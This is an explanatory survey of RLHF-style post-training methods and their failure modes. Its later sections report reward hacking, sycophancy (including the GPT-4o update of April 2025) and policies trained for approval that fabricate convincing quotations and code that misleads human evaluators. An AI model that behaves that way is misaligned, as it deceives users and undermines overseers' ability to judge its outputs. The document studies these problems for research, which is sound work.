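### What PPO did for InstructGPT

The InstructGPT results from 2022 were the first widely known evidence that this procedure improves a general assistant. Labelers preferred the models trained with PPO, followed by the model trained on demonstrations, GPT-3 with a good prefix, and plain GPT-3. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone. GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 collections of language tasks won 29.8% and 26.8% against the same model.

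InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41% of the time) on tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of its size. When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement, and the model still accepted false premises and hedged at length on simple questions.

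PPO also made the model worse at some older tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues largely repaired this by mixing in ordinary pretraining. They added γ log π(*x*) to the PPO objective for text *x* from the pretraining data, where γ is a second weight. The mixed version, which they call InstructGPT, kept more of the earlier skills than PPO alone, and labelers liked its answers about as much.

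These comparisons don't isolate PPO's contribution, because only the final model had learned from the labelers' rankings as well as their demonstrations. The gain could come from PPO, the rankings or both.

### Replacing the value network with a group

The value network is expensive and has to predict the score of an answer from its first few words, which is often close to guesswork. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and their average reward is the baseline. With rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$ for *G* answers, the advantage of answer *i* is

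$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The rest of the update is much like PPO, including the clipping.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and a program finds two correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a smaller step for each wrong one. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

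GRPO saves memory, but it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas PPO's value network can in principle identify where an answer went wrong. If a solution reaches the right result despite a faulty third line, GRPO makes that line more probable too. It also requires the policy to generate several answers to each prompt.

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, ran into noisy rewards, unstable training and entropy collapse in their first GRPO runs. In entropy collapse, the policy's choices become almost deterministic, which leaves little variety within a group to learn from.

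### Rewards from a check

GRPO became popular together with verifiable rewards, where a program compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on it. The algorithms above work unchanged, since they only require a numerical reward, but the optimal policy is different. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal policy solves it 65% of the time with β = 0.5 and 97% of the time with β = 0.2. The relative probabilities of the correct solutions are the same as in the reference model.

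Removing the penalty is also less harmful here than with a learned reward. Every correct solution earns the same maximum reward, so the policy can produce any mixture of them and still be optimal. The policy also has no learned scorer whose mistakes it could exploit. A check can still be wrong, as when a faulty function passes three weak tests and earns the same reward as one that works. Zhang and colleagues list inadequate specifications and unreliable execution among the problems developers have to manage.

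### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, goes back to comparisons between answers but removes the reward model and the sampling. It begins with the formula for the optimum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So if a policy is optimal for some reward, we can recover that reward from its probabilities, apart from the term with *Z*. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the logarithms of π*/π_ref are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each minus log *Z* = 1.03.

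The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and *Z* is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Substituting the formula into that loss, with the policy in training π_θ in place of π*, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

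where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward. Training the policy on preference pairs is then the same as fitting a reward model whose scores happen to be the policy's own log-probabilities.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The steps shrink as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows. When the preferred answer's reward is 3 higher, the model predicts the label with 95% confidence, and the update has about a tenth of its initial weight.

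The cancellation that simplifies DPO also makes its loss depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected answer's from 0.30 to 0.03. With β = 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.18. But training has also moved 0.37 of the policy's probability to other answers, which may be better or worse than the two that someone judged.

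Raheja and Pochhi identify another weakness, this one in DPO. PPO's KL penalty acts on every answer the policy writes during training, whereas DPO's is built into the formula for the optimum and constrains the policy only if training reaches that optimum. If each pair appears once in the data, with a single winner, widening the gap between winner and loser always lowers the loss, so the loss doesn't stop the policy from moving far away from the reference model.

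Several variants change the loss to deal with this. If *z* is the gap between the implicit rewards, DPO minimises −log σ(*z*), which keeps falling as the gap grows. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) minimises (*z* − 1)², so it shrinks the gap if it exceeds 1. SLiC-HF minimises max(0, 1 − *z*), so it stops widening the gap once it reaches 1. Other methods change the inputs. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, which should reduce the preference for long answers.

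### What is lost without fresh answers

DPO takes much less compute than PPO. It needs no reward model or value network, the policy does not have to generate text during training, and the same dataset can be used to train many models. The drawback is that the judgements cover only answers written before training. If the policy develops a new undesirable behaviour during training, no label in the dataset will penalize it.

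Raheja and Pochhi describe this as a problem of coverage, meaning how well the judged answers represent those a policy might write. They cite a theoretical result by Song and colleagues that methods such as DPO need a dataset that covers every policy they might produce, whereas methods that sample as they train need it to cover only the best policy.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares learning only from the initial policy's answers with an on-policy version of DPO, in which the current policy writes a new batch of answer pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO runs on the new labels. Each round brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the kind of answers the target policy would give. In the paper's model, a learner that sees only the initial policy's answers must collect about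 100 times as many comparisons as before to reduce its error tenfold, while the on-policy learner needs only a fixed number of additional comparisons. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the judge applies them faithfully and that the policy has a simple mathematical form, none of which holds for a real system.

Their experiments agree with the direction of the theory. In the first, a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts using labels from a larger reward model. One version trained for five rounds on fresh summaries, while the other made five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the version with fresh summaries kept improving, while the version with fixed data levelled off early and even got worse after its first pass.

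The second experiment trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat prompts, with a fixed reward model labeling the pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. Before this training, the model scored 31.97%.

| Method | Fixed answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 3 passes or rounds | 41.26 | 45.44 |
| Preference distillation, 3 passes or rounds | 36.45 | 43.99 |
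| REBEL, 5 passes or rounds | 33.85 | 42.90 |

Preference distillation trains on the reward model's predicted probability that an answer wins, whereas DPO uses only which answer won. REBEL trains the generator so that the gap between two answers' log-probabilities matches the gap between their rewards.

Fresh answers improved scores for all three methods by 4 to 9 points. For DPO, the advantage came from the later rounds, since the first round reached only 39.83. However, DPO with fixed answers did better on TruthfulQA (57.16 against 55.54) and on a set of school science questions.

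When people judge the answers, each new round also means waiting for them and paying them again. Kim and colleagues used a reward model to label everything, as most developers with this kind of pipeline do. Their theory also offers a cheaper compromise, in which developers choose carefully, before training, which answers to compare and then need only two rounds to reach the target.

### Putting the feedback in the prompt

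A simpler alternative is to include the feedback in the model's input. Training minimises −log π_θ(*y* | *f*, *x*), where *f* is the feedback on answer *y*. The model learns what good and bad answers look like, and after training, the user's program includes good feedback in the input to get a good answer.

Fernandes and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Liu and colleagues put earlier answers in the prompt in order of preference, separated by phrases such as "is a worse answer than", and trained the model to write the best one. Korbak and others applied a similar idea to pretraining, using a preference model's toxicity scores, and their model wrote less toxic text than one pretrained in the ordinary way. This approach can use rejected answers and written comments, which plain imitation discards. But it depends on how well the model has learned what the labels mean, and the training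 data has no label for answers better than any it contains.

### A pipeline from 2025

Developers now combine these methods. Zhao and colleagues describe a shift from training on demonstrations alone to sequences of imitation, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning and transfer from stronger models. The *Olmo 3* report documents one such sequence in full. Its reasoning models, called Think, go through three training stages after pretraining.

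The developers first trained the model to imitate long reasoning traces, then applied DPO. For each preference pair, they took the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model. They assumed the strong model's answer would usually be better, so nobody had to judge individual answers.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with a modified version of GRPO. It has no KL penalty, and it skips groups in which every answer earns the same reward. The source of the reward depends on the task:

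| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program compares the final answer with the known one |
| Coding | A program runs tests |
| Precise instructions | A program checks each constraint, such as a word limit |
| General chat | A language model grades the answer |

Verifiable rewards have therefore replaced learned ones wherever a program can check the response, leaving a learned judge for requests such as explaining the moon landing to a child. *Nemotron-Cascade*, also from 2025, uses a different order: after imitation, it starts with RLHF against a learned reward model, then trains on precise instructions, mathematics, coding and software engineering, one after another. Both pipelines keep a learned reward, but it plays a smaller part than in InstructGPT, where it was the only reward.

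The way the update runs has also changed. Zhang and colleagues describe systems in which some machines write answers, others score them and others adjust the weights. Waiting for the longest answer to finish leaves expensive hardware idle, but carrying on without waiting means that some answers come from a policy that is several updates old. Even training on fresh answers is then slightly out of date, so developers have to limit the age of answers or correct for it.

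### Does the feedback matter more than the method?

In their 2023 preprint, Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the benefit of these techniques "seems to be in the feedback itself" more than in the choice of method. They observed that many methods improved on models trained without feedback, and that early results suggested simpler methods might outperform RLHF. They acknowledged that nobody had yet compared the methods on a large scale.

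Their first observation is weak support for the claim. If every method beats no feedback, feedback is clearly useful, but the methods could still differ greatly. One study in their own survey is evidence against the claim. Glaese and colleagues compared training a model to imitate approved dialogues with training it by reinforcement learning against a reward model. People preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning, which also broke fewer rules.

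Later experiments have partly supported the claim. Malik and colleagues found that PPO with any decent reward model performed roughly as well as DPO. But the quality of the feedback can matter far more than this result suggests. Lai and colleagues found that training succeeded with one judge and collapsed with another of almost equal accuracy.

The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that the choice of loss matters less when the judgements concern what the policy is currently writing. The best and worst of the three methods were 7.4 points apart with fixed answers and 2.5 points apart with fresh ones. Collecting judgements of fresh answers is part of the method but also changes the feedback the model gets, so method and feedback are hard to separate. The version with fresh answers also received three or five times as many distinct labels. A fairer test would give the fixed-answer version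 an equally large set of answers from the initial model. The theory predicts that it would still fall behind, but the experiment does not show this.

Details of the method can also matter more as training goes on. REBEL measures divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference model. In the three-answer example, one round at β = 1 gives the third answer a probability of 0.53. A second round multiplies the probabilities by the same factors again, which raises it to 0.80, the same as a single round at β = 0.5. Further rounds approach the collapse that the penalty was supposed to prevent. In the chat experiment, REBEL peaked at 43.81 in its third round and then declined. A corrected version, which subtracts the reward already reflected in the policy, had reached 44.07 after five rounds and was still improving.

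None of these studies compares all of the methods using the same prompts, the same judge and the same number of labels, which would settle most of the question. Kim and colleagues did not run PPO or GRPO, and Malik and colleagues did not test DPO with fresh answers. Until that comparison is done, the claim is best supported for methods that already learn from fresh answers and least supported for the choice between fresh and fixed ones.

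## What goes wrong when a model is trained for approval?

Each stage of the pipeline replaces what developers want with something easier to measure. They want correct and useful answers, but they ask people which answers look best, then train the policy on a reward model's predictions of those judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats correctness, human approval and the training score as three different rewards. An answer that wrongly puts the moon landing in 1968 may score well because labelers don't check dates, or because the reward model favours long answers more than the labelers do. A more accurate reward model would correct its excess preference for long answers, but it would also reproduce the labelers' mistakes about dates more faithfully.

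### Rising scores and falling quality

Following this process with human judges is expensive, since a curve requires measurements at many points in many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

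The proxy's score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, which is the pattern known as overoptimisation. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score for best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

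Gao and colleagues write the coefficients *a* and *b* as α and β, but neither is related to the penalty weight β. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between reward models. The gold score starts at 0, *a* describes its early gain, and *b* describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where it equals *b* times *d*.

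With invented coefficients (*a* = 1 for both methods, *b* = 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning), the curves look like this:

| *d* | KL divergence | Answers sampled in best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.23 |
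| 8 | 64 | Out of reach | – | −0.32 |

The number of samples in best-of-*n* can be calculated from its divergence, which is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues found their best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

The two methods use divergence differently, so comparing them within a row of the table is not fair. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

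Larger proxies had a smaller *b*. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with size, so a larger reward model gave about the same early gain but let training continue longer before quality fell. With *a* = 1, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference, but going over the same ones four times had no effect.

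A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results, with half the error of a quadratic function of the divergence.

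### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy would explain a smaller gain than expected, but not a loss. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then score, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

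Quality falls only if the proxy's relation to the gold score changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contains only cases where longer answers are better. It learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, even though the extra length no longer improves them. They attribute most of *b* to such failures outside the training distribution, and the shortfall in *a* to noise.

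This account predicts a higher gold score at the same distance if developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training, as Anthropic did each week in the last phase of HH-RLHF. If training covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the predicted score rises by *b d* log *k*. In the invented example, three rounds would raise the gold score at *d* = 3 from 1.35 to 3.00. The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. Fresh comparisons also do not change the loss from noise.

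### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Choosing the best of *n* answers then raises the reward by about σ√(2 log *n*) on average and produces a KL divergence of about log *n*, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Bai and colleagues had observed this pattern, but the Bayesian account of RLHF did not explain it.

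The comparisons set a separate limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and they contain no information about any others. If *K* is the divergence allowed and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain over the initial policy can be at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

This bound holds however the developer fits the reward model. It suggests letting *K* grow in step with log *M*, so doubling the number of comparisons allows only about 0.7 more units of divergence.

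Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000, and let each proxy choose among up to 8,192 stored answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score rose roughly in line with √(log *M*), which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to *M*. But log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two forms in that experiment. For the larger proxies, the square-root form fitted significantly better. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so their method imitates ideal training but leaves out the problems that occur in a real run.

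### Where to spend expert labels

A reward model can look accurate on ordinary answers and still fail once optimisation begins. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a judge that overrates a few rare, bad answers. Suppose the original model writes such answers once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge scores them 1 point above good ones. With a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies their odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it writes a bad answer 96% of the time.

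Having experts check a sample of the original model's answers is unlikely to reveal this. If there are 100 equally rare kinds of bad answer and each label corrects only the answer it applies to, the paper's formulas imply that even 71,000 labels could leave a policy that gives bad answers more than 70% of the time.

In envelope sampling, Dandapanthula and colleagues instead optimise a model against the flawed judge first, then have experts label its answers, with extra weight on the rarer ones. They use these labels to correct the judge before the real training run. In the example, about 1,500 labels would be enough. They tried the method on clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy. It reduced reward hacking in both, whereas correcting the judge with the original model's answers did not. The theory assumes the true reward is close to the judge's score, which developers usually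 cannot verify. The method also still needs experts who can recognise a bad answer.

Other defences make the reward estimate more conservative. Developers can combine several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree, or subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the score. Work cited by Aouad and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake.

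### What a synthetic judge leaves out

Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition. Their curves therefore measure how far a proxy diverges from the gold model, but not how far human judgments diverge from the truth. They call this the main limitation of their work. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball, a trick that even a perfect model of the feedback would have rewarded.

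A synthetic judge is also unusually easy to imitate. Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy models were both GPT-3 models and may have shared errors that people would not make. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, while InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Aouad and colleagues partly addressed both problems by using different model families and repeating some experiments with random noise in the labels. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels, and the results followed a similar curve with a slightly looser fit. Unlike random noise, however, a mistake that most people make does not average out as data accumulates.

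### Longer answers

Length bias probably comes from both people and reward models. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and others in which a policy trained against a reward model that predicted Stack Exchange votes wrote longer but worse answers. They also cite research by Kabir and others in which people approved wordy answers that contained errors.

In OpenAI's 2020 project, people and the reward model judged the same edited summaries, which helps separate the reward model's errors from human bias. When an edit made a summary shorter, the reward model preferred the new version nearly 14 percentage points less often than people did. That gap is the reward model's own error. People also preferred these shorter versions less often than edited versions in general, perhaps because they were biased towards length or because the shorter versions left out something useful.

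One possible remedy is to penalise length directly. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the human ones in the dataset. The penalty changed the win rate at each level of divergence, but overoptimisation remained and may have got worse. Presumably, a policy can exploit other simple features when length is penalised. They also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. This fits the report on *Nemotron-Cascade*, where answers grew longer mainly under the smaller reward model.

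### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user says or implies even when it is false or unwise. Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in existing preference data. They found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views, according to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

A mild preference of this kind can have a large effect, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain. Take a user who believes that the moon landing was in 1968. Suppose that labelers prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the date 60% of the time, and that the original model agrees 20% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits the labelers exactly gives agreement an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, the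 optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$:

| KL weight β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The reward model makes no mistake here. It predicts the labelers' choices correctly, and training turns their 60% preference into near-certain agreement.

When scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, the average score of each group is not always enough to predict the result of training. Shapira and colleagues show that agreement increases if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the other, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Corrections have the higher average score, 0.5 to 0.3. With β = 10, which is light optimisation, training makes agreement slightly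 rarer. With β = 1, the rare high-scoring answers carry enough weight to make agreement more common. A developer who tests only light optimisation could therefore conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy. The shift is smaller when the original model hardly ever endorses the false belief, because training has little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level, so the policy stays as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. The developer needs a way to detect such agreement, and the method does not remove sycophancy that the model already had. In their experiments, they found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the policy's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried.

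### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

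The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that a user's stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse. Its earlier, simpler explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

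OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. The user trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged.

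By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours and reversed the whole update, not only the new reward signal. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions.

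The trial is evidence that human judgement was at least part of the cause, because it measured users' own reactions rather than a reward model's scores, and users liked the flawed model. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the model with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it can't show whether the reward model exaggerated users' taste for agreement or how much the other changes contributed.

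### Confident and convincing errors

People who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer may judge it by how sure it sounds. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking and others as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive. In their own experiment, Wen and colleagues tested the broader concern that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

For one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long texts, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. For the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. The researchers trained the models with PPO against three rewards: a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments, a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and, for programming, a check that the program passed the two simplest tests. The check stood in for human judges, who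 in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
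|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct after RLHF than before. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise.

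The trained policies fabricated more convincing evidence. One supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The policies' arguments were also less often self-contradictory. The programs they wrote became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. On the question task, evaluators more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% certainty. But confident wording, fabricated evidence and better logic appeared together in these answers, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of confident wording.

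In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious flaws in the question task. The code cut the texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened texts as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the text. The policy often lacked the information to identify the right answer, and the reward could not favour it, so persuasion was the main thing left to learn. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy chose the same option (A or B) about 98% of the time.

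Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full texts, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They did not test whether the newer model or one of the other changes made the difference. They also did not repeat the human evaluation, the version with the other reward model or the programming task, where they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They report that Wen's team defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design, but their paper does not mention it.

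The evaluator results still hold, since people approved wrong answers more often after this training, which they would not have done if the policy had learned only to exploit quirks of the reward model. But the reward that encouraged persuasion had no access to the evidence, a flaw that ordinary RLHF need not have. The programming results are somewhat more convincing because the reward ran real tests, although it was programmed to imitate hasty judges rather than to model anyone's preferences. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and the policy misled people far less often.

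Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when hired annotators provide the judgements.

### Loss of variety

A model can collapse onto a few answers, which the KL penalty is meant to prevent, even when neither the labelers nor the reward model is wrong. Suppose a model can tell ten equally useful bedtime stories, each with a probability of 10%, and 60% of labelers prefer the one about rabbits to any of the others, purely as a matter of taste. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, the optimal policy tells the rabbit story 14% of the time. If β is 0.1, it tells that story 87% of the time, even though 40% of labelers would choose the other story in any given comparison. The training objective rewards each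 answer separately and does not reward giving different answers to different people.

Random errors in the reward model would have the same effect. If labelers were evenly split but the reward model scored the rabbit story 0.41 too high, the policy would narrow by the same amount. The finished policy looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer would have to ask new labelers to compare the stories and check whether their choices match the predicted 60%.

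Some narrowing comes from neither source. DAPO reports that a policy's choices became almost deterministic during mathematics training, where a program checked the answers and human preferences played no part. In the exact optimum, answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, but an algorithm that learns from a limited number of samples reinforces whichever correct answers it happened to draw.

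## Why is the critic absent when the finished model answers?

When a finished policy flatters a user or invents a quotation, usually no critic checks the answer before the user reads it. After PPO, most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy and generate text by simple methods, such as greedy decoding, according to Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*. What goes missing depends on how the developer trained the model:

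| Training method | What evaluated the answers | What happens to it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A reward model for complete answers, a value network for unfinished ones | The reward model does not run, and developers often neither save nor release the value network |
| GRPO with a learned reward | A reward model or a judge | It does not run, and no value network existed |
| GRPO with verifiable rewards | A test or a known answer | A new question usually comes without either |
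| DPO | People or models that labelled pairs before training | No separate critic ever existed |

The reference model is usually absent too. DPO's implicit reward compares the policy with the reference model, so the policy alone isn't enough to compute it.

### What "baked in" can mean

Training moved probability towards answers that the critic scored highly, so every new answer reflects earlier evaluations. But the policy computes probabilities for the next token and never has to compute a score for the answer. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the worst answer 18% of the time, and nothing in ordinary generation marks that answer as worse than the others.

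Korbak and colleagues describe two ways to produce answers from the target distribution, which they call the posterior. Variational inference adjusts the policy's weights in training until its distribution is as close as possible to the target, as in RLHF with a KL penalty. Sampling leaves the reference model unchanged and uses a program to filter its answers.

The three-answer example shows that both can reach the same place. Suppose a program draws an answer from the reference model and accepts it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the answer, it draws another. With β = 1, it accepts the three answers 14%, 37% and 100% of the time. The accepted answers then appear in the proportions 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, exactly those of the optimal policy, although nobody has trained anything. (A real reward model has no known maximum,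 so a practical filter would be less exact.)

The filter needs about 2.6 draws per accepted answer with β = 1 and 4.0 with β = 0.5, and the critic has to score every draw. Korbak and colleagues compare filtering and training as methods of inference, not by the computation they require, but the two also differ in how much scoring they need. Suppose training requires a million scored answers. With β = 1, the filter would score about 2.6 million answers for every million requests. The trained policy writes one answer per request and needs no scores after training.

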